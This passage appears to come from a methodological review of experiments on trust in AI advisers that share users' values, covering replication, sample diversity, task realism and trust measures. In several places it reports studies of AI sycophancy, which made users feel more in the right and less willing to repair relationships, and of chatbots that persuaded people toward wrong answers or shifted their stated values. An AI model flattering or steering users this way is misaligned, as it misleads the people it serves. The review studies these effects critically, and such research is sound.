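Among the experiments on value similarity described so far, Yokoi's repeat with 609 people is the closest to a direct replication. It found an effect that two smaller experiments had not. Ullman and colleagues saw the opposite pattern. Small samples can hide real effects as well as produce false ones. Yokoi's repeat came from the same line of research, so confirmation by an independent team would be more convincing.

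Other studies support the general idea without replicating a particular result. For example, Park and colleagues, like Mehrotra and colleagues, built AI advisers from each participant's values, but they used different dilemmas and asked people to choose an adviser instead of rating their trust. Agreement between such studies is useful, but if they disagree, it is hard to tell which of their many differences is responsible. A second publication about the same participants, such as the companion chapter on Experiment 2, is not a replication.

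Cost is one reason why replications are rare. Collins (2025), a practitioner who looks for ways to use AI in financial decisions, argues in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that many experiments depend on purpose-built software that nobody else will rebuild. In his experience, fewer than 10% of papers have openly available data, and most researchers do not answer requests for it. He expects no wave of failed replications, but only because few people will attempt any. This is his impression from several hundred papers, not a systematic count, but it suggests that the absence of failed replications is not reassuring.

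Researchers with limited money have to choose which studies to repeat. *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, a guide from another RO-MAN workshop, recommends choosing by what people would learn from the result, not by how famous the study is or how easy it is to run. By that standard, Bhat and colleagues' second experiment is a strong candidate for repeating, because it measured trust and performance in the same people and left the question about performance open.

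### Results that nobody publishes

Researchers and journals publish significant results more readily than nonsignificant ones. This publication bias makes exaggeration worse, because the estimates that would balance the inflated ones stay unpublished.

Ortloff and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −.29 in between-subjects studies and −.24 in within-subjects studies, compared with −.48 in psychology. Publication bias would produce this pattern, and so would reporting effect sizes only for significant results. But researchers who expect a large effect can also sensibly recruit fewer people, so the correlation is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it.

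Some of the studies on alignment give less reason to suspect selective reporting. Bhat and colleagues published an experiment in which adapting to the user brought no detectable gain in trust, and Cohn and colleagues described their early failures. But readers can't know how many other teams found no benefit and didn't publish.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. It leaves a public record of studies even if researchers never publish them, and it shows which analyses they planned. When Cohn and colleagues rescored their data, for example, a preregistered scoring method would have let readers see whether the researchers were testing the hypothesis or looking for a better measure. Cheng and colleagues preregistered their experiments, as did Liu and Moore. Leichtmann and colleagues found that preregistration of human-robot studies was still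 uncommon in 2022 but increasing.

But preregistration doesn't give a small study more statistical power. If the true effect is d = 0.33, researchers who preregister an experiment with 24 people will still miss it two times out of three.

Meta-analysis can make up for low power, because many small studies together may contain enough people, but it can't restore missing results. If 50 teams each published a significant result from 24 people, and the true effect was 0.33, the combined estimate would be about 0.57. Its narrow confidence interval would make it look far more reliable than any single study, although it would be just as wrong.

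This field also has fewer meta-analyses than medicine or psychology. *Researcher-Centered Design of Statistics* (Kay, Nelson and Hekler, 2016) found only 56 on human-computer interaction in the field's main digital library, three of them from CHI. There are now several on robots. Leichtmann and colleagues discuss two about trust, one covering 45 studies and the other covering 20 studies of children, with a total of 977 participants. The latter review found that researchers defined trust inconsistently, many studies were too small and effects varied widely.

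A meta-analysis of alignment and trust would have the same problem to a greater degree. An average over studies that matched values, driving goals, verdicts or faces would not describe the effect of matching any one of these. Combining studies that changed the same thing and measured the same outcome would be more useful, but there are few so far.

### When a small study is enough

Critics can take the objection to small samples too far. Caine calls it a myth that samples below a certain size are invalid. Each extra participant adds some information, though less than the one before. Small studies can reveal obvious problems with a new system at low cost. Bartlett and colleagues also defend underpowered studies when participants are hard to recruit or when the study is a first step towards a larger one, provided that the researchers report the power and word their conclusions cautiously. Military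 medics, for example, are too hard to recruit for a study of thousands.

The best defence of a small study is that it was meant to detect a large effect. By the calculation above, detecting a d of 1.15 takes only eight or nine people, so the 24 in Experiment 2 were more than enough to detect the rise in trust.

Researchers rarely know beforehand that an effect is large, and a large estimate from a small study is weak evidence that it is, because small studies overstate the effects they detect. This problem affects results that only just reach significance, like that of the cruise control experiment, but not Bhat and colleagues' trust result, because that result is far beyond the threshold for significance.

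The defence also has to be made separately for each outcome. There were enough students to show a rise in trust, but too few to settle whether performance rose.

Finally, the size of an effect can depend on what researchers compared the aligned AI with. In Experiment 1, the non-learner already reflected the priorities of similar people, and average trust in it differed by only 0.01 from average trust in the adaptive learner. A study would need about 1,800 people to detect a difference that small.

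## Checking who took part

More participants make an estimate more precise, but only for the kind of people who took part. The participants in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues all lived in the United States, so recruiting ten times as many people there would not have shown how people in Indonesia respond.

### The WEIRD critique

*The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) introduced the term WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, for the societies that most research participants come from. It cites a count of participants in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology students.

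A narrow sample can mislead because people in other societies may respond differently. Henrich and colleagues compared results across societies and found that WEIRD participants were often outliers, even where researchers had assumed that people do not differ. For example, societies vary in how strongly people experience the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal.

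Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their comparison because researchers already expect values to differ between societies. But the effect of sharing values with an AI could still be the same across societies, because two people with opposite values may each trust an AI that shares their own.

The effect could differ among people who look for different things in an adviser. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024), an audit of research on social media, cites a finding that Arab users treat the output of fitness trackers as advice, while WEIRD users treat it as instructions. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, describe psychological studies in which many people from non-Western populations agreed more strongly that roles and duties describe a person better than inner traits do. In the theory behind the alignment claim, shared values are a clue to an adviser's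 motives. People who judge an adviser mainly by how well it fills its role may rely less on that clue, though this is a conjecture.

### How narrow the samples are

Several teams have since checked who took part in studies in the fields that alignment research belongs to. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) covers the main conference on human-computer interaction, and *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) covers human-robot interaction. Peters and Carman reviewed user studies of explainable AI, meaning AI that gives reasons for its decisions.

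| Audit | Studies covered | Western samples | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linxen and colleagues | 2,768 papers, 2016 to 2020 | 73% of findings | 61% of papers gave no detailed information on country |
| Seaborn and colleagues | 827 studies, 2006 to 2022 | 75% of the 272 studies that gave a location | About two-thirds of studies gave no location |
| Peters and Carman | 206 papers, 2012 to 2022 | 81% of the 107 papers that described participants' background had only WEIRD samples | 48% of papers gave no such description |

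The Western share could be anywhere from 25% to 92%, depending on where the robot studies that didn't report a location took place. It is probably in the upper part of that range, because Linxen and colleagues found that papers rarely named the country when readers could assume it was the United States.

Other audits found similar results. According to *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), 84% of 128 papers from a conference on fairness and accountability in computing had only Western participants. In psychology, *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu et al., 2026) examined 1,293 samples in British journals from 2021 to 2023 and found that 8.7% of participants came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa. One reason is that researchers recruit locally. *WEIRD FAccTs* reports that 81% of papers on human-computer interaction studied people in the country where the authors worked.

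The participants were also unusually educated and often young. Linxen and colleagues found that about 70% of participants in papers that described education had been to college. The average age was 24 or below in about a third of the robot studies that reported it.

Researchers often draw conclusions about more people than their samples represent. Peters and Carman found that 63 of the 87 papers with only WEIRD samples (72%) drew conclusions about users or people in general. So did 7 of the 11 papers with mixed samples (64%), which had better grounds for it. In 193 of the 206 papers, they found no sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences in how people respond to explanations. Readers therefore have to check a study's methods section to learn which people it studied.

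### Who took part in the alignment studies

| Study | Country | Participants | Relation to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | United States | 54 University of Michigan students, with average ages of 22.6 and 21.4 in the two experiments | Played a soldier in a video game |
| McVay and colleagues | United States | 64 members of the Air National Guard and Army | Most were combat medics |
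| Cheng and colleagues | United States | 2,405 adults, online | Imagined a quarrel or discussed their own |
| Luettgau and colleagues | United Kingdom | 2,302 adults chosen to represent the population, online | Most discussed their own problems |
| Li and Xu | China | 145 and 116 people | Imagined dilemmas |
| Yokoi and Nakayachi | Japan | 665 students and 1,214 graduates | Imagined accidents and medical decisions |

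These studies cover more of the world than one might expect from the audits, but unevenly. The Japanese and Chinese participants said how much they would trust or consult an imaginary AI. The studies that also looked at team performance, well-being or people's relationships all took place in the United States or the United Kingdom.

Only the medics had professional experience of the decisions they were judging. Participants without such experience are typical of the wider literature. In Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers.

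Expertise could change the effect of alignment in two ways. Experts can more easily notice wrong advice, so they may lose less by trusting an AI aligned with them. They may also have firmer priorities. A medic who has treated casualties has probably thought about whom to treat first. A student in the search experiment may never have weighed a soldier's health against time before setting a slider on the screen, so an AI that matches that setting may be matching a preference the student has only just formed.

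### When participants hold similar values

A narrow sample can also make alignment look less useful than it is. Bhat and colleagues describe their students as relatively homogeneous. This similarity meant that personal alignment could add little to a good default in their first experiment.

A simple model shows how much the sample matters. Suppose an AI gives every user advice based on the same weight for health, and that the cost of a mismatch grows with the square of the distance between this weight and the user's own. Averaged over users,

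average cost = (distance from the AI's weight to the average user's)² + (standard deviation of users' weights)²

A better default reduces the first term. Only adapting to each person removes the second. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| Users | AI's default weight | Cost due to the default | Cost due to differences between users | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar (standard deviation 0.05) | Equal to the average | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
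| Similar | Off by 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| Varied (standard deviation 0.2) | Equal to the average | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Varied | Off by 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

An AI that fits every user perfectly would remove all the loss from poor fit. If the users in a study are similar and the default is good, that gain is tiny, and researchers might conclude that personal alignment is hardly worth having. In a varied population with an equally good default, the gain would be 16 times as large.

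If the users in a study are similar to each other and the default AI suits them poorly, researchers would find a large benefit from personal alignment, but a better default would provide 94% of that benefit without adapting to individual users. The study of military medics may be an example, since its baseline AI was possibly a poor fit for them. Samples of similar users can therefore understate or overstate the value of personal alignment, depending on the AI used for comparison.

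The model also suggests that the people missing from most studies could benefit most from alignment. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) notes that widely used AI systems tend to reflect WEIRD values. If so, the default fits users in other societies less well, and aligning the AI to them would help more. Adjusting the default for each country could provide some of that gain.

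Similar ages and education are only indirect evidence that participants share values. Readers can learn more by checking whether the researchers report how much participants' values varied and how far the comparison AI's values were from the average participant's.

### Experiments in several countries

The best way to find out whether an effect holds across countries is to run the same experiment in several of them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this to study how humanlike a chatbot is, rather than its values. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Everyone chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The researchers varied the chatbot's design, for instance by giving it a human name, an informal tone and uneven response times. They also varied its sociability, making it either warm and empathetic or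 factual.

Participants then played a trust game. Each received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the AI decided how much to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of d = 0.2 in either direction. They did send more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25).

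The results by country are less certain. In Brazil, a more humanlike chatbot raised reported trust. In Japan, humanlike design without the added sociability lowered it. But each version had only about 100 people per country, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.4 or larger. Comparing three versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries also produced 108 estimates. About five of these would be statistically significant by chance even if the chatbot's style had no effect anywhere. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory, although their paper's title emphasizes them.

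Making the AI more humanlike did not change how competent people thought it was or how well they thought it shared their goals. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is why trust stayed the same. Their explanation fits the view that shared goals matter for trust, but the experiment did not vary those goals, so it cannot confirm this.

*COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) found a different pattern. In the study, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria read simulated conversations with a chatbot and rated the chatbot. In some conversations, it behaved like a companion, for example by validating the user's feelings or claiming to have emotions. Indian and Nigerian participants trusted the chatbots more than Americans did. Companion-like behaviour slightly lowered trust overall, and this effect did not differ significantly between countries.

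So the level of trust can vary between countries while the effect of a change in the AI stays the same. If Americans rated a generic AI 4.0 and an aligned one 4.5, and Nigerians rated them 5.0 and 5.5, alignment would add half a point in both countries. But the evidence that the effect was the same in all four countries is not strong. The average effect on trust was so small that the researchers could easily have missed differences between countries.

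Samples from two countries often differ in more than nationality, which also weakens comparisons of trust levels. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a questionnaire tested on American and Chinese adults. In one round, the Americans were 42 years old on average and the Chinese participants 32. Anthis and colleagues found that older people trusted chatbots less, so the ten-year age gap could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

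People may also understand the same task differently. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, argue that varied results in economic games may reflect different interpretations of the situation rather than deep psychological differences. One person may treat the trust game as a gamble and another as a favour to return. Assigning versions of the AI at random within each country helps, because the groups given each version then start from the same mix of interpretations, but it doesn't guarantee that the game measures the same thing in every country.

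A sample can include many countries and still lack diversity. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries, all of them WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

### Online panels

Most of the large samples in this literature come from online panels, whose members take part in studies for pay. These panels make it easy to recruit thousands of people in several countries, but their members are not typical of those countries. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on getting people to think before they use a chatbot, recruited participants through the panel Prolific in Canada, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the participants analysed, 97.5% had an undergraduate degree. *SCOOTER* (2025), which also used Prolific, reports that its participants were mostly young, with many South Africans and few people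 from Asia.

Panel members may also have taken part in many similar studies. Someone who has compared several chatbots for pay may quickly guess why an AI is repeating their values back to them.

Some participants do not pay attention. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues kept 2,400 responses after excluding about a third of everyone who responded: 874 people who failed an attention check, 260 whose written answers showed they had not paid attention, and 78 who failed the panel's own quality standards. In *Who Thinks First?*, only 47 of 445 people (11%) failed the checks. The two studies used different checks, so these figures don't show which panel is better.

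Inattentive participants usually make effects look smaller. If 30% answer without reading, and an aligned AI raises trust by 0.5 points among the rest, the measured difference is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points.

Answers written by language models could distort the results in either direction. Participants can paste the questions into a chatbot, whose fluent replies may well pass a check for coherent text, so the exclusion figures do not show how many of the remaining participants did this. If the chatbot fills in the values questionnaire, researchers will align the AI to the chatbot's answers instead of the participant's values, which could hide a benefit of alignment. If it also fills in the trust ratings, they may follow the pattern that the questions seem to suggest, which would exaggerate the effect. Researchers can reduce the risk by blocking pasted text or by testing some participants in person.

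### When results from a narrow sample carry over

Many researchers reply that experimental effects often hold across very different samples. Henrich and colleagues partly agree, since they expect people in all societies to share much of their basic psychology. They think it is reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that people vary little in what is being studied, or if the sample lies near the middle of the human range. WEIRD participants are often outliers, so they often fail the second condition. Whether the first condition holds depends on which part of the alignment claim is in question.

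The idea that people tend to trust like-minded advisers comes closest to meeting this standard. Experiments in Japan, China and the United States mostly support it. Some have the weaknesses described earlier, but the results agree well enough to make the idea a reasonable first guess for a country that nobody has studied.

We have less reason to generalise about how much users benefit. Random assignment can give a fair estimate of the effect among Michigan students, but the benefit also depends on how much users' values vary and how well the existing AI fits them. Both can differ between populations, so users in Lagos could gain much more or much less than the students did, even if they respond to shared values in the same way.

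## Checking the task and the measure of trust

Even with a representative group of users, an experiment can give misleading results if its task differs from what they would do with a real AI. In Bhat and colleagues' search game, a student who followed bad advice lost health points. A real soldier could be injured or killed, and so might treat the adviser differently.

### What a simple task gains and loses

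A testbed is the simplified task or simulation in which researchers run an experiment. It gives them control, because every participant faces the same situation and only the AI differs. Researchers can also choose questions with a known right answer, so that they can score participants' decisions.

Simple tasks are also cheaper to run. For one vignette experiment, Cheng and colleagues recruited 832 people, paid each $2.50 for 12 minutes, and kept 804. To get 800 people for the live chat, they recruited 1,713, because more than half could not recall a conflict similar enough to the kinds under study.

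The drawback of this convenience is that participants often have nothing to lose. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and argue that trust requires vulnerability, so a study without it measures something other than trust. Twelve studies had no element of vulnerability. Of the 65 quantitative studies, only 20 gave decisions real consequences, such as winning or losing money. Most used virtual consequences, such as game points or an imagined car accident, which may not feel like a risk. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the scenario's credibility 1.5 out of 7.

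Testbeds also tend to exclude experienced users. In 59% of the papers, participants had no experience with either the system or the task. Testbeds offer participants few options, often only to accept or reject one recommendation, and make it hard to stop using the AI. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes an AI's advice can close the app, ask a friend or put off the decision. Paid participants usually continue to the end, so the data include people who would otherwise have stopped using the AI after its first bad answer.

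The main studies differ widely on these features:

| Study | Task | What participants could lose | Experience of such decisions | Choices | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Imagine a hostage rescue | Nothing | Imagined the role | Rate five agents and pick one | No |
| Lee | Imagine choosing patients to treat | Points | Imagined the role | Keep own plan or switch | Yes, under the scoring rules |
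| Bhat and colleagues | Search a town in a video game | Health and time in the game | Students playing a soldier | Send the robot or go in | Scored by each person's own priorities |
| McVay and colleagues | Judge AIs in triage scenarios | Nothing | Mostly combat medics | One of two AIs, with no way to refuse both | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Discuss a past conflict of their own | Possibly a relationship | Lived through it | Open conversation | No |
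| Luettgau and colleagues | Discuss a personal problem | Health, career or relationships | Their own life | Open conversation, then weeks to act or not | No |

Participants had only points at stake in the two scored tasks, and the two tasks with personal stakes had no right answer. Therefore, none of these studies could show that people with something to lose made more correct decisions.

### When the task changes the answer

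*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether a simplified task gives the same result as the real one, though it studied an AI's explanations rather than its values. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. It explained its judgments with photographs of similar meals for half of the meals, and with a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

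In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a proxy task that researchers often use because it is easy to run. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice with explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
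| Correct decisions in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI that showed similar meals more in the proxy task and the AI that showed ingredients more in the real task. Both differences were small but statistically significant, and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have picked the version that people trusted less in the real task.

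Trust was also a poor guide to performance within the real task. When the AI was wrong, people did much worse with the version they trusted more. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, because the AI was usually right.

A difference in attention probably explains the reversal. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict its decision, but when judging a meal they can skim them and accept the advice. When the researchers asked 11 other people to do the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but even being asked to talk may have made them behave less like ordinary users.

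The "real" task was also a testbed, since nobody ate the meals. The experiment therefore shows that two simple tasks can give different results, and that the results from the one closer to actual use are safer to rely on.

The results also depend on whether participants find out if the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. One version of the model always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found the two models equally persuasive.

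In the search game, participants soon learned whether a building held a gunman, but someone who asks an AI whether to change careers may not know for years whether the advice was good. Among the quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, 60% gave immediate feedback and hardly any delayed it by a day or more. If people trust an aligned AI more than they should, experiments with instant feedback will make the problem look easier to correct than it is.

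### Imagined quarrels and real ones

The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured the same outcomes in written vignettes and in live chat. The effects in live chat were about one-third to two-thirds as large as those in the vignettes. The effect on people's belief that they were in the right was 1.03 points in live chat, compared with 2.07 and 1.55 in the vignettes. The effect on their willingness to repair the relationship was −0.49 in live chat, compared with −1.34 and −1.04 in the vignettes.

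It is tempting to conclude that realism shrinks the effect, but much else changed as well:

- The conflicts in the chat were more ambiguous than the quarrels in the vignettes.
- Participants in the chat discussed something that had already happened. Some may have apologised long before, which would leave them little to repair.
- They could argue back, while vignette readers saw a single reply.
- In the vignettes, the critical reply followed the argument of a person who had condemned the behaviour. In the chat, the AI had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and had to make its own case.

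The group averages add to the doubt. The averages below are approximate because they are calculated from the differences and percentage changes in the published results.

| Average (1 to 7) | Vignettes, tone also varied | Vignettes, source also varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right, after the critical AI | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| In the right, after the sycophantic AI | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
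| Willing to repair, after the critical AI | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Willing to repair, after the sycophantic AI | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt about equally right in all three experiments. The effect was smaller in the chat experiment because people who talked to the critical AI still felt fairly right. They may have resisted its criticism or had a better case to begin with. Without a neutral group, we can't use the data to distinguish these explanations.

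The effects in the two vignette experiments also differ by about half a point on this measure, although both experiments used the same four quarrels. That difference is half the gap between the larger vignette effect and the live one. To isolate the effect of realism, researchers could use the same AI with two groups, one discussing their own conflicts and the other imagining being in those same conflicts.

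### Why testing the model alone is not enough

The most extreme simplification is to leave out the user, as developers do when they judge a model by its answers to a fixed set of questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such results hold when people use the models. The researchers gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or any source they liked.

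| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. The project's summary goes further and says that readers are better off searching online or using their own judgment. This result is evidence that the model didn't help, but it doesn't show that using one did harm.

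The knowledge was in the models but did not reach the users. According to Bean and colleagues, the chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, and people struggled to tell them apart. The answers also varied greatly with the user's wording, such as whether someone mentioned that a headache had developed suddenly. Neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

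The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting users to supply details they left out. Only a test with users can show whether they are. A higher score on a medical exam would not, since the older models already had very high scores.

The same applies to alignment. Hu, Ray and colleagues' triage software matched a target profile in about 85% of its choices. This shows that a model can follow a profile, but not that a medic would notice the match or decide better because of it.

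### Different measures of trust

Even with a good task, the result depends on how researchers measure trust. Five kinds of measure are common:

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What people say about the AI, usually afterwards | Versions differ, and one score hides changes during use |
| Slider after each decision | How stated trust rises and falls | A single question may not capture trust, and repeated questions interrupt the task |
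| Following advice | What people do | People may have decided the same way without the AI |
| Delegation | Willingness to hand over a decision | Usually hypothetical, and depends on whether people can refuse |
| Game with real money | How much people risk on the AI | Mixes trust with generosity and fear of betrayal |

Questionnaires are the most common measure of trust, but Vereschak and colleagues found 21 different ones in 32 papers. In 19 of these papers, the researchers had altered the original questionnaire, for instance by dropping questions, without checking that the altered version still worked. Only 22 of all 83 papers defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. Two studies that both report "higher trust" may therefore have measured different things.

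Terms for behaviour vary too. Vereschak and colleagues use "reliance" for asking an AI for advice and "compliance" for following it, while most of the studies discussed so far use "reliance" for following advice.

Two measures used in the same study often agree only loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more also followed it more, but the correlation was .425, so the two measures shared only about 18% of their variation. The correlation was negative within each of the study's three groups, which received different explanations or none (−.35, −.17 and −.35, the second not significant). This can happen if the groups with higher average trust also followed the advice more, while the more trusting people within each group followed it less. In that case, the overall correlation reflects differences between versions of the AI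 and has the wrong sign for users of any one version.

Physiological measures of trust have worked no better. In the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, neither heart rate variability nor sweating showed any relationship with trust.

We should expect some disagreement between ratings of trust and behaviour, because attitudes are only one cause of behaviour. A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Counting how often this student follows the AI would measure the lack of alternatives as much as trust. Ratings can also mislead. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones.

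Asking participants one question can also change how they answer the next. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, showed 192 people images that an AI had labelled. Some participants had to agree or disagree with each label, while others only acknowledged it. All then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future. Those who had to agree or disagree first were consistently more willing to delegate, although the AI was right only 48% of the time.

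An experiment that asks participants for a judgment at every step could therefore overstate how willing people would be to delegate to the same AI in ordinary use. This need not distort the difference between an aligned and a non-aligned AI if every group answers the same questions, but it makes absolute figures, such as the share of people who would delegate, unreliable.

### How reliance can rise while appropriate reliance falls

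In this invented example, extra reliance does harm. A person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with each of two AIs, and each AI is right 60 times.

| | Non-aligned AI | Aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 45 | 50 |
| Right advice, rejected | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 30 | 15 |
| **Reliance** (all advice accepted) | 55 | 75 |
| **Appropriate reliance** (right accepted + wrong rejected) | 75 | 65 |

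Reliance rises by 20 decisions, but appropriate reliance falls by 10, because most of the extra advice the person accepts is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, appropriate reliance equals the number of correct decisions. A study that reported only how often the person rejected right advice would show an improvement, because that number falls from 15 to 10.

Few researchers have separated their results this way. Vereschak and colleagues found that only four of the 25 papers that recorded behaviour did anything similar. The practice has since become more common. Most of the studies in the later review by Raees and Papangelis appeared between 2023 and 2025.

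The table still leaves out what the person would have decided alone. Suppose that of the 60 times the aligned AI was right, the person had already reached the same answer 40 times. The AI could correct the person only in the other 20 cases, and the person changed their mind in 10 of them. They accepted 83% of the right advice, but it corrected only half of the mistakes it could have corrected. Suppose also that the person had the right answer in 20 of the 40 cases where the AI was wrong, and kept it in 15. They resisted 75% of the advice that could have misled them.

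Raees and Papangelis call these two shares relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and about half of the studies they reviewed report them. These measures are especially important for alignment because users also accept an AI's answers more often when it gives the answers they already had, as may have happened in the search game.

To calculate these shares, researchers have to ask participants for a decision before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. But Vereschak and colleagues point out that people outside experiments rarely get a recommendation after deciding. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people make better use of advice if they have to commit to an answer first. Such studies may therefore make people look more careful with AI advice than they normally are.

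Researchers can make these counts only when a task has a right answer. Park and colleagues note that personal and moral advice may not have one. Shared values should matter most for this kind of advice, so appropriate reliance is easiest to measure in tasks where aligning AI to a user's values can help the least.

### What simple tasks can still show

Many researchers who use simple tasks want to know whether a mechanism exists, not how large its effect is in everyday use, and a clean comparison is better for that than a lifelike one. Cheng and colleagues followed this reasoning when they began with vignettes to establish that sycophancy changes people's judgments, then moved to live chat, where they had less control. Every main effect kept the same direction in live chat and changed only in size, so the vignettes had served their purpose.

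The defence is weaker when a task removes something the mechanism depends on. Buçinca and colleagues' proxy task reversed the result on trust, probably because it forced people to study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. Li and Xu's chart of an adviser's values could have a similar effect, since a user busy with a task may never notice what an AI values.

Stakes matter for the same reason. Participants who only imagine a hostage rescue lose nothing if an agent's motives are bad, so their answers may reflect how much they like similar agents rather than how much they trust them.

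A task can also be too simple to show a benefit. Better advice could do little to improve scores in the search game, so the lack of a clear gain there is weak evidence about tasks in which people need the help.

Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments take a lot of time and money and could slow research down. They call for cheap tests that correctly predict what happens in real use. Researchers would first have to validate such a test against realistic experiments, and there are hardly any on alignment to users.

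## Designing a study that could settle the question

None of the experiments described so far randomly assigned people to an AI that shared their values, compared it with equally accurate alternatives, and followed the people for weeks to see how they fared. A trial that did all three is feasible, because researchers have already tried most of its parts.

A trial could have participants use an AI for four weeks to plan their household spending. Some of the advice would concern facts, such as what a phone contract costs over two years, and some would depend on values, such as whether spare money should go towards savings, comfort, the environment or time with family. Because researchers can check the facts but sensible people disagree about the values, the trial could vary the accuracy of the advice separately from the values behind it.

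### Measuring values before anyone meets the AI

The researchers measure each person's values at least a week before the trial, in a survey that doesn't mention the spending task. Akbulut and colleagues similarly presented their intake survey, which took a median of 26 minutes, as an eligibility check.

It matters when researchers measure participants' values, because talking to an AI can change the answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed AI-written reply. The brief conversations temporarily shifted people's reported values towards personal concerns. Researchers who measured values after the first session would therefore align the AI partly to its own influence on participants.

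The survey should include trade-offs from the task itself, such as how much extra someone would pay for a greener energy tariff. A general questionnaire is not enough, because in the hostage study, the agent that best matched people's questionnaire answers was not the one that seemed most like them. The survey should also repeat some questions a few days later, because an AI can't match preferences that change from week to week.

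A pilot study then has to show that people can notice the match. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw pairs of feeds built from their own Twitter timelines and picked the one ranked by a given value. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared an AI meant to embody their values with an "anti-user" version. They told the two apart easily on personal questions, but some gave both high ratings on questions about meaning in life. If participants in the pilot can't tell the versions apart when planning their spending, the task needs to change before the trial begins.

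### Whose values the AI follows

The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of three versions:

- The matched AI follows the participant's own values.
- The mismatched AI follows the values of another participant, picked at random.
- The ordinary AI has no value profile.

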